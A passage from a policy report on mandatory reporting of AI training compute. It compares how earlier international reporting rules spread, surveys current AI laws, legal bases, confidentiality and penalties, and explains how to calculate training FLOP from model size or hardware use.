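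FATCA counts against the view that a first mover leads by example. American market power made FATCA possible, but it also let the United States get most of what it wanted without accepting the common rules.

The standard has also needed changes. People can hold crypto assets without a bank, and the original rules mostly did not cover these assets. In 2023, when the standard was nine years old, the OECD adopted amendments and a separate crypto framework, which take effect from 2026, according to Mondaq's *CRS 2.0 And CARF Explained*.

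### Finance: one code for every firm

During the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to work out which firms owed money to which, partly because different databases recorded the same company under different names and codes. A legal entity identifier is a single code for each company or fund that takes part in financial transactions. It identifies a firm rather than measuring a quantity such as tonnes of fuel, but regulators need something like it to combine reports from several countries without counting a firm twice.

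The American initiative came from the Office of Financial Research, a new office in the Treasury, which set it out in its *Statement on Legal Entity Identification for Financial Contracts* (2010). The office said that if a universal identifier existed by 15 July 2011, it planned to propose a rule requiring firms to use it in the data they reported to the office. It did not draw up an American code for others to copy. The plan gave everyone with a say in the design a deadline and some assurance that a large market would adopt the result. The deadline passed, but that August the Office of Financial Research (2011) reported significant progress, including talks among regulators from several countries on the principles of the system.

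Financial firms were mostly in favour. In a joint letter, their trade associations asked the Treasury to coordinate with other regulators on a single standard and complained mainly about the tight timetable, according to the industry body GFMA. Firms had wanted a common identifier for years but had failed to create one. A code is of little use to a firm whose trading partners don't use it. GFMA's *Frequently Asked Questions* credits the G20 and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, with helping overcome this obstacle after the crisis.

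Regulators set up a committee to oversee the global system in 2012. Its first chair came from the US Treasury and its vice-chairs from France's central bank and Japan's financial regulator. In a 2017 brief for the Office of Financial Research, the three wrote that the collective action problem was solved for derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset), and that the identifier was spreading to private funds, insurers and the companies within large banking groups. They were describing their own work, but the system did fare better than the earlier private attempts.

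The global system was broader than the American proposal, which concerned only data reported to one US office. The United States joined it and did not keep a rival code. This is the only one of the cases, including shipping, in which the first mover had no working system of its own to defend, which may be relevant.

### Pollution: a slow spread without leverage

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial facilities that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report each year how much of it they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each facility by name.

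The inventory applied only to factories in the United States, so a foreign company could ignore it and still sell its goods there. Foreign governments had no reason to object to it, but also no particular reason to copy it. The idea spread through the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio and OECD guidance issued in 1996, and became part of a treaty only in May 2003.

That treaty, the Kyiv Protocol on Pollutant Release and Transfer Registers, came out of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2004) described it as the first legally binding multilateral agreement on such registers beyond the EU's own borders. It entered into force in October 2009. The protocol requires each party to run its own public register, rather than creating a single worldwide one.

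Any UN member can join, yet InforMEA, a UN information service on environmental treaties, lists only 38 parties. Most are European, and the United States is not a party. InforMEA expects the registers to reduce pollution because no company will want to be known as one of the biggest polluters.

This case is the weakest of the four as evidence for the value of moving first. The protocol came seventeen years after the American law, and the EU had set up a register in the meantime. European governments may well have been following each other more than they followed the United States.

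### When companies and governments resist the report itself

Two recent European rules show that reporting can be controversial even when nobody has to pay, though the airline case might suggest otherwise.

The EU's methane regulation, in force since August 2024, applies to importers of oil, gas and coal as well as to European producers. In 2025, importers had to begin reporting on the methane emissions associated with their fuel. From 2027, they were supposed to show that foreign producers monitored, reported and verified their emissions to a standard equivalent to the EU's.

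In December 2025 the US government asked the EU to exempt its gas from the EU's methane emissions law until 2035. A document described in Reuters' *US demands EU exempt its gas from methane emissions law* (2025) called the law a "critical non-tariff trade barrier" and asked the EU to delay reporting of American emissions data if it would not repeal the law. Washington also wanted the EU to treat American methane rules as equivalent to its own. Industry sources thought the EU was unlikely to agree, because the Trump administration was rolling back US reporting requirements and had moved to suspend some of them for the oil and gas sector until 2034.

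The EU at first refused to change the law. Then the war with Iran disrupted energy markets, and importers warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel. In June 2026 the Czech Republic and Slovakia asked for a postponement of at least three years in a note, *Impacts of the Methane Regulation on the EU energy security* (Council of the EU, 2026). In July the Commission waived penalties for three years, and in October it proposed a one-year delay, according to *EU countries, Parliament agree to delay methane regulation by two years* (Arab News, 2026). Negotiators settled on two years, which moves the main duty to January 2029. The Parliament approved the deal by 341 votes to 224, according to *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (The Brussels Times). The deal then needed the Council's formal endorsement.

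The dispute was partly about penalties, which the American ambassador said posed too great a risk for US oil firms. But this rule was also harder to defend than the one for ships, because importers do not hold the necessary data and have to get it from producers abroad, who may not have measured anything. The EU also needed American liquefied gas, which had replaced much of its Russian supply, so its threat to turn away fuel that did not comply was not very believable.

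The other rule covers the ways aircraft warm the climate other than through CO2, such as the trails of ice crystals that form behind them. The EU has required airlines to report these effects since 2025 but does not charge for them. IATA objected to the reporting requirement itself. In a letter to the Commission, its director general, Willie Walsh, argued that current science could not produce accurate figures and that participation should be voluntary. He also wanted the rule to cover only flights within the EU, because a wider scope would raise concerns about extraterritorial effects.

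For 2025 and 2026, the EU limited the duty mainly to flights within the European Economic Area and from there to Britain and Switzerland. Airlines may use default values where they lack data, but Airlines for Europe's *Non-CO2 MRV* (2026) notes that these are conservative maximum values, so an airline that relies on them may report a worse result than its real one. The Commission must also report by the end of 2027 and may then propose legislation to reduce non-CO2 effects. Airlines therefore had reason to be wary of both the doubtful measurement and the regulation that might later be based on it.

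### Which conditions recur

The table compares these cases with shipping on five conditions that might help a reporting rule spread. The entries are judgements, and several are debatable. Times run from the adoption of the first rule (for finance, from the American statement) to the adoption of the international one.

| Case | Control of market access | Existing international body | Simple common unit | Low cost of reporting | Industry dislike of duplicate rules | What followed |
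|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' CO2 | Yes, through ports | IMO | Yes, tonnes of fuel | Yes | Strong | Global system after 18 months; EU kept its own |
| Airlines' CO2 | Yes, through airports | ICAO | Yes, tonnes of CO2 | Probably | Strong, at least later | Global scheme after 8 years; EU kept its own |
| Bank accounts | Yes, through US payments | OECD and G20 | Yes, balance and income | No, at first | Some | Common standard after 4 years; US stayed out |
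| Financial identifiers | Partly, through a planned US rule | Financial Stability Board and G20 | Yes, one code | Yes | Strong | Global system after about 2 years; US joined |
| Factory pollution | No | UN Economic Commission for Europe | No, many chemicals | Unclear | Little sign of it | Treaty after 17 years; US stayed out |
| Methane in imported fuel | Yes, but weakened by need for gas | No binding counterpart | Yes, but hard to measure | No | Some | Nothing yet; EU delayed its own rule |

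An existing international body is the only condition that all five successful cases share. It probably helped, since it gave governments a place to negotiate and staff to run what they agreed. But such bodies exist for most cross-border subjects, including many on which governments take no action. Even the IMO, which set up a data system, has not introduced a carbon price.

Reporting seems to spread faster when the first mover controls access to a market that foreign companies want. The first mover had at least some hold over foreign companies in the four quicker cases. It had none in the pollution case, which took by far the longest and led to a treaty with few members. This control also depends on the first mover's willingness to turn companies away. The United States could credibly threaten banks with a withholding tax, while the EU had trouble threatening its own gas suppliers.

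A common unit matters too, but perhaps less than whether the company already has the number. Ship operators and airlines know how much fuel they buy, and a bank knows what is in an account. Methane is measured in a simple unit, the tonne, but importers still could not fill in the form. Strong leverage seems able to make up for high cost, since banks complied with FATCA even though it was expensive.

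Companies' dislike of duplicate rules can also lead them to support a global system. Shipowners opposed the European law and then promoted the IMO's system as the alternative to it. Airlines did something similar much later. Brazzola writes that the industry until recently regarded CORSIA as inadequate, but IATA and the main European airline association now want to strengthen it, evidently to keep the EU's charge off international flights. This pressure helps a global system only if companies believe that the regional rule will survive. They have less reason to ask for a global rule if they think they can get the regional one repealed, which was the aim of the American request for a "full repeal" of the methane law.

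A more basic problem with the comparison is that the first five cases are in the table because an international system followed. People write histories of the Common Reporting Standard but seldom of a national reporting duty that no other country copied, so the failures are hard to find and nobody seems to know how many there are. Suppose market access backed four out of five rules that spread and the same share of those that did not. A government then could not use market access to judge whether its own rule was likely to spread.

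The methane regulation only partly fills this gap. It is the closest of these cases to a failure, but it was adopted only in 2024, and the EU's aviation law had not led to a global scheme at that age either. A proper test would take every national reporting duty from some period, such as the 1990s, and follow each for 20 years whether or not it spread. Without such a test, the successes are more useful for ruling out necessary conditions than for confirming them. The tax case shows that a reporting rule can spread even if it is not cheap, and the pollution case shows that one can spread, slowly and not very far, without any leverage over foreign companies.

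## Choosing the legal power and the reporting duty

A legislature that wants compute reports has few laws to copy. Several laws contain a compute threshold, but most use it only to decide which developers must meet other duties, such as publishing a safety plan. Of the laws in force in December 2026, only the EU's AI Act appears to require developers to record their total training compute and give it to a regulator on request. The United States came closer to regular reporting in 2023 and 2024, under an executive order that the next president revoked.

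### Executive order or statute

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this threshold the "first living example" of its kind. Companies also had to report how they protected the model, who held its parameters and how it had performed in safety tests.

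A second duty applied to anyone who acquired a large cluster. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes this as a single data centre with very fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that speed would take about 320,000 A100 chips, and a cluster running at it would perform 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days. The owner had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. Oddly, the order required an exact figure for clusters but did not expressly require one for training runs, where the developer had to report only that a run was above the threshold. Harned also pointed out that developers were learning to spread training over several data centres, which could take them outside a rule written for one.

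The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. Congress did not have to vote, so the duty took effect quickly. Three months after the signing, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was about to start implementing the duty, with companies reporting to the Commerce Department. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

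In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to put the reports on a regular schedule. Each quarter, a company would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and any cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s that it had or planned to acquire in the same period. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. But the department never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

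Executive power proved a weak basis for the duty, since one president created it by signing an order and the next ended it the same way. Officials never received a full year of quarterly reports, so they gained little of the experience that is a main reason for reporting early, and any baseline they had begun to collect now has a gap of almost two years. A final rule might have lasted slightly longer, because an American agency must normally consult the public before it repeals a regulation, but the new administration would have had little reason to keep it. Critics also doubted that Congress had meant a defence production law to support continuing oversight of commercial software, and the order ended before any court could rule on the question.

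A government could still use an executive order as a pilot, sending a single survey to the largest developers while its legislature works on a bill. The answers would show which questions companies misunderstand. But the permanent duty belongs in a statute, because repealing a statute takes another vote. A statute can allow its technical details to be changed later. For example, the European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold without going through the full legislative procedure.

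### What the existing laws require

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and classifies such a model as presenting systemic risk. The July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that the model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate other models on its own initiative. A provider can ask for a reassessment of such a designation after six months if it has new reasons.

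The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Read literally, this lets a developer show that it has passed 10^25 without saying by how much. The full figure belongs in the technical documentation, which under an annex to the Act must cover the computing resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this documentation among the duties of all providers of general-purpose models, whereas notification applies only to those whose models present systemic risk. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they present systemic risk. The provider keeps the documentation and supplies it on request, so the EU is entitled to the figure but has no set date for receiving it.

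The Commission could close much of this gap without new legislation by requesting the compute section of the documentation from every provider of a systemic-risk model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents and other information needed to show compliance. It is less certain whether the Commission could make this a yearly routine, because the power exists to check compliance and not to gather statistics.

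The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq gives it as the 29th. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects.

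The Act also requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began to apply. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document from February that gave low priority to the criteria for designating such models and to a method for estimating energy use. That might explain some of the delay, but the Commission does not need those criteria to list models that pass the compute threshold. Even a list of names without figures would help, because outsiders could notice if a well-known model were missing.

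California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six duties for them. All covered developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a model, report serious safety incidents, set up a channel for whistleblowers and tell employees about their rights. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular assessments of catastrophic risk. None of the six duties requires developers to report how much compute they used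 to train a model.

Ziosi (2026) says in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the developers it covers, and its main duties concern safety plans and incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws, including Illinois's SB 315, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could apparently comply with all three without disclosing any compute totals.

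South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how serious its risks are. A company whose model meets the threshold and these conditions must manage the model's risks over its lifetime and send the results to the science ministry. Here too, the law uses compute to decide which companies are covered, but the report they send is about risk management.

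| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Must the developer report its training total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, in documentation supplied on request |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s | Not expressly, though owners had to report a cluster's capacity |
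| US Commerce Department proposal | Never final | 10^26 operations; clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s | Only that a run exceeded the threshold, unless the department asked for more |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Similar framework to California's | Apparently not |
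| South Korean AI Basic Act | In force | 10^26 FLOP, with other conditions | No |

A jurisdiction with a law like California's could start compute reporting with a short amendment. Large developers already send the state a risk summary every three months, and the amendment could require that summary to include the compute used for each training run. The public transparency report would be a worse place for the figure, since competitors would read it.

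### Which developers the law can reach

The AI Act relies on access to the EU market, which gives the EU the same kind of leverage over developers that its ports gave it over ships. The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026). An American developer that trains its models in Texas must comply if it sells them in France.

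The drawback is that the duty depends on the model being placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that keeps its most capable model for its own researchers may therefore have nothing to notify. Harned describes how a company could also train a large "teacher" model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, never offer it in Europe, and use it to train a smaller "student" model that is nearly as capable. The student would be sold in Europe, but its own training might fall below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the student on other grounds, and the EU's counting rules may include some of the teacher's compute.

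A law can instead apply to developers based in the jurisdiction. This would cover models that never go on sale, and California already requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. Several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, but in most other jurisdictions a law limited to local developers would miss nearly every large training run in the world. It would also give companies a weak reason to move the legal entity that trains their models out of the jurisdiction.

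The third option is to base the reporting duty on where the chips are. An operator cannot move a data centre abroad to avoid a filing, and it can report independently of the developer, which gives the regulator a second figure to compare. Boak mentions a similar draft rule from the Biden administration for American cloud companies that rent servers to foreign AI developers. But developers can easily rent chips in another country. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this practice that month, after Chinese developers had used overseas data centres to rent chips subject to American export restrictions. A reporting law based only on the location of chips would not cover a run once the developer moved it abroad.

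Most jurisdictions should probably base the reporting duty on market access. Any company that sells an AI model in the jurisdiction, or has an affiliate that does, would report every training run above the threshold, including runs abroad and runs for models it never releases. This goes further than the AI Act and may bring complaints about extraterritorial reach, but it is much lighter than what the United States demanded of foreign banks, because developers already have the figures and face no charge based on them. The law should also require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, as South Korea does for large ones, so that the regulator has someone to send questions and fines to.

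### Who receives the report, and when

Governments have chosen different kinds of agencies to receive reports. EU providers report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. California uses its Office of Emergency Services, New York an office within its financial regulator, and South Korea its science ministry. An emergency agency is a sensible place to report an accident, but checking a compute total requires engineers who can tell whether it fits the model's size and the chips used to train it. A government may have to hire these engineers whichever agency it chooses. Companies should report to only one agency, because two agencies that receive the same figures at different times will end up with different versions.

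What a compute figure can be used for depends on when the developer reports it. Suppose a developer approves a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP on 1 February for a model it intends to sell worldwide. It starts training on 1 May, finishes on 1 August and releases the model on 1 October.

Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the European Commission by 15 February, because it knows on 1 February that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission confirms that the duty applies when providers know they are developing such a model. Under the American proposal, the developer would have reported the same run in the next quarterly notice, because training was due to start within six months. In California, the developer would publish a transparency report without the compute total before the October release. Under an annual system like the one for ships, the authority would receive the figure the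 following spring, perhaps eight months after training ended.

An early report gives the authority time to ask questions, but it contains only a plan, and developers abandon some runs and extend others. A later report contains the actual figure, which negotiators would need for a baseline, but by then the model may have been on sale for months. The cost of filing is low enough for a law to require both. The developer could report the planned total within two weeks of approving the run, correct it if the plan changes by more than, say, a quarter, and file the final total within 30 days of the end of training.

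Companies should also file a short return in any quarter when they have no large runs. Otherwise the authority cannot tell a company that had no large runs from one that forgot to report or chose not to. A false return is easier to punish than a failure to report, because someone at the company has signed it.

A new law will miss earlier models unless it requires companies to report them. The AI Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission. The simplest way to get a baseline is to have each company file a single return listing its large training runs from the previous few years. Some of the compute figures will be rough, so the law should let developers mark them as estimates without risking a fine.

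### Confidentiality

The statute should make individual figures confidential by default and specify which officials may see them and which totals the authority may publish. An annual total for all companies would show the public how fast training compute is growing, provided there are enough companies that nobody can work out one developer's share. With only four or five reporting companies, even an average may reveal too much, and the authority might do better to publish a range. If the legislature may later want to exchange figures with other governments, it should say so in the original law, because companies could fairly object to a new use of data they had supplied in confidence.

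The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers the handling of confidential figures when the regulator brings a case. A company that faces a possible fine may see the documents the Commission relies on, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers and experts, who may not be employees of the company, may see the unredacted file. If one of them joins the company or another in the same market within three years of the end of the investigation, both must tell the Commission. The company has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. These rules would suit compute reports quite well, since one developer's figures could easily become evidence in a case against another.

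Since outsiders cannot check confidential figures, the authority must be able to do so itself. In November 2026, several civil society groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rested on companies' own declarations. Among other things, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the letter). The implementing regulation already lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including access to its parameters and the computers that host it. But that access is for evaluating the model, and the computers that serve it to users may hold no record of how it was trained. A reporting law should therefore require developers to keep cluster logs and invoices for several years and to show them to the authority on request.

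### Penalties

Penalties for noncompliance differ widely between the laws. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw a model from the market. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review, and the penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller ones have duties under the act but face no civil fine for ignoring them. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines in the first year.

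For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum would be less than 2 per cent of the computing cost of a single training run of 10^26 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimated at roughly $70 million. A fine as small as California's would not deter a company from reporting a false figure if doing so could protect a valuable secret or keep the company out of stricter rules. Companies may comply anyway because they care about their reputation or hope to influence later legislation, but a regulator shouldn't depend on that.

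A very large penalty can also be hard to impose. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The methane rule showed how such pressure can work. The AI Office says it prefers informal dialogue with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. Campaigners quoted by Soares want the office to act early because they believe the first three to six months of enforcement will set the tone for years.

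Penalties for compute reporting can be more graduated, because it is usually obvious when a filing is late. The law could impose a modest fine for each day of delay, without requiring proof of intent, and reserve penalties based on turnover for companies that knowingly submit false figures or destroy records. An honest error that the company corrects itself should carry no penalty, at least in the first years, since the system exists partly to find out where the counting rules are unclear.

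### Legal risks for an American state

A US state can pass a reporting law faster than Congress, but three kinds of legal challenge could overturn it. The first is pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot strike down a state law by itself, so the greater danger is an act of Congress that expressly forbids states to regulate the subject. A state could reduce conflict with any future federal reporting rule by accepting the federal compute report in place of its own. This would also address the complaint that companies must file the same information repeatedly.

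Federal foreign policy can also pre-empt a state law. California once required insurers that did business in the state to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, so that Holocaust survivors could claim on them. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. Like a compute reporting law, the California law mainly required companies to report information. A state that justified compute reports as preparation for a treaty would invite the same argument, but the argument would be weaker if the state wanted the figures to protect its own residents. The state should also leave any exchange of data with foreign governments to the federal government.

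Opponents could also argue that the state is regulating business beyond its borders. The Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade between states, and a training run may take place far from the state that requires the report. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The justices refused to invalidate a law merely because it had large effects elsewhere. Reporting compute is also a far smaller burden than rebuilding barns to comply with the pork law. The state's position would be weaker against a company that neither operates nor sells anything there, so the duty should not extend to such companies.

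The third challenge would rely on the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to force people to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because this probably compelled them to express opinions on controversial subjects. In November 2025 the same court temporarily blocked a California law on reporting the financial risks that climate change poses to companies, but not one on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. The order was brief, so it is only slight evidence that judges will treat a quantity more leniently than a narrative about risk. Still, a compute total is about as factual as a disclosure can be, and a confidential filing does not force a company to tell the public anything. A requirement to report only compute is therefore probably easier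 to defend under the First Amendment than the safety frameworks that states already require.

The November 2026 elections made Congress less likely to override state AI laws and states more likely to pass them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, took six more governorships for a total of 30, and gained full control of six more states. Democrats also won the office of attorney general, which enforces laws of this kind, in five states. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Many candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance rather than compute reporting, but the new majorities will probably be open to AI legislation.

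In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws that are less stringent than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Under such an act, a state's compute reporting duty would probably remain in force if the federal law contained nothing comparable, although companies could dispute which of two different duties is more stringent.

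Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A compute reporting duty might have a better chance as part of a bill that the president has other reasons to sign. Supporters of tighter chip export controls were already trying this in November, by attaching their proposals to the annual defence bill. Until a federal reporting duty passes, new compute figures are most likely to come from a Commission request under its existing powers or an amendment to a state law such as SB 53.

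## Counting the compute of a training run

A law that requires developers to report training compute must also specify how to calculate it. Developers can calculate it from the model's design and training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. Both methods take only a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to decide what the total should include, for example whether to count a failed run or the training of a second model that wrote some of the data.

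### Counting from the model

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, a model first makes a forward pass, in which it processes some tokens and predicts what follows each of them. A backward pass then works out how to change every parameter to reduce the error. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic. The total is therefore

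training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula suits a dense transformer. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters for every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is old but a convenient example, because Meta published more about it than most developers publish about their models. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Llama 3.1*, a technical summary of the release.

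6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure as its training budget.

The number of tokens has to include repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the token count in the formula is about 10 trillion. A developer that entered the size of its dataset instead would report less than a hundredth of the real total.

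In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters. The developer should count only these active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, does in its estimates. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, as having 671 billion parameters, using 37 billion of them per token, and training on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pre-training therefore took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. With all 671 billion parameters, the formula would give 6.0×10^25, which is 18 times too high and above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A hurried reader of the EU guidelines could make this mistake because they define the parameter term as the total number of parameters, although they offer the formula only for some dense models.

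The formula also leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the same passage. For training Llama 3.1 405B on one passage of 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 1.99×10^16 FLOP, whereas NVIDIA calculates 2.17×10^16, which would bring the whole run to 4.1×10^25 FLOP. The 9 per cent difference is tolerable, but attention takes up a larger share of the compute as passages get longer, and at 128,000 tokens it would require roughly as much arithmetic as everything else together.

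A footnote in the EU guidelines is meant to address this. It allows the formula if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. Any large model passes that test, because it has billions of parameters and passages have perhaps a million tokens at most. The test appears to come from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which applies it to the model's width (16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B), not its parameter count. The Commission probably made a mistake, which it should correct before developers train mainly on long passages.

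The gap can be larger for small models. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, *UberWeb* gives 7.2×10^23 FLOP. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), a paper on making training runs predictable, gives 9.46×10^23 FLOP for a model of the same size and data, which is 31 per cent more. Attention probably explains most of the difference.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method starts from what the chips could have done:

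training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. Large runs lose speed because chips wait for data from one another and whole clusters stop when a component fails.

Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B on the H100, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic that Meta used. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

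30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.1×10^26 FLOP at peak

3.8×10^25 ÷ 1.1×10^26 ≈ 35 per cent

Someone who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. Meta put it at about 40 per cent in the main phase of pre-training, which gives 4.4×10^25 FLOP, 16 per cent more than the first method. The chip-hours probably include restarts and other periods of lower utilisation. The Commission assumes 50 per cent in its worked examples, which would give 5.5×10^25 FLOP, about 45 per cent more than the first method.

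The two methods are not fully independent. Nvidia's page defines utilisation as the FLOP that the model's design requires, divided by the FLOP the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. If a developer measures utilisation this way and multiplies it by the chip-hours and peak speed, the result is the same FLOP figure it had already calculated from the model's design.

A more useful check is for the regulator to calculate the utilisation itself, by dividing the developer's compute total by the peak for the reported chip-hours, as in the second line above, and to judge whether the result is plausible. For a large run in 2024, 35 per cent was ordinary. A figure of 5 per cent would suggest that the developer had left out part of the training, while 90 per cent would suggest that it had left out some of the chips. The check is stronger if the chip-hours come from a cloud company's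 invoices.

Checking the implied utilisation would also catch clumsy errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a project that tests AI research assistants, includes a claim that training DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours. The correct figure is 2.788 million. The claimed figure is a thousand times too high and would imply a utilisation of 0.03 per cent.

### Eight-bit and sixteen-bit arithmetic

Chips can store each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and its peak 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. DeepSeek was among the first developers to train a very large model in 8-bit arithmetic, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the results with 16-bit training.

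DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speeds for this work. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives 2,048 chips and 55 days, or 2.70 million chip-hours, which roughly confirms that figure.

| | Against the 16-bit peak | Against the 8-bit peak |
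|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1,979 trillion FLOP/s |
| Possible FLOP in 2.788 million hours | 9.9×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 |
| FLOP from the model's design | 3.3×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 |
| Utilisation | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |

Both utilisation figures correctly describe the same run, but combining the utilisation from one column with the peak from the other gives the wrong total. A utilisation of 33 per cent with the 8-bit peak would give 6.6×10^24 FLOP, twice the real total, while 17 per cent with the 16-bit peak would give half of it. Neither peak is exactly right, because DeepSeek mixed the two formats. Another possible error is to use the even higher peak advertised in Nvidia's data sheets, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero.

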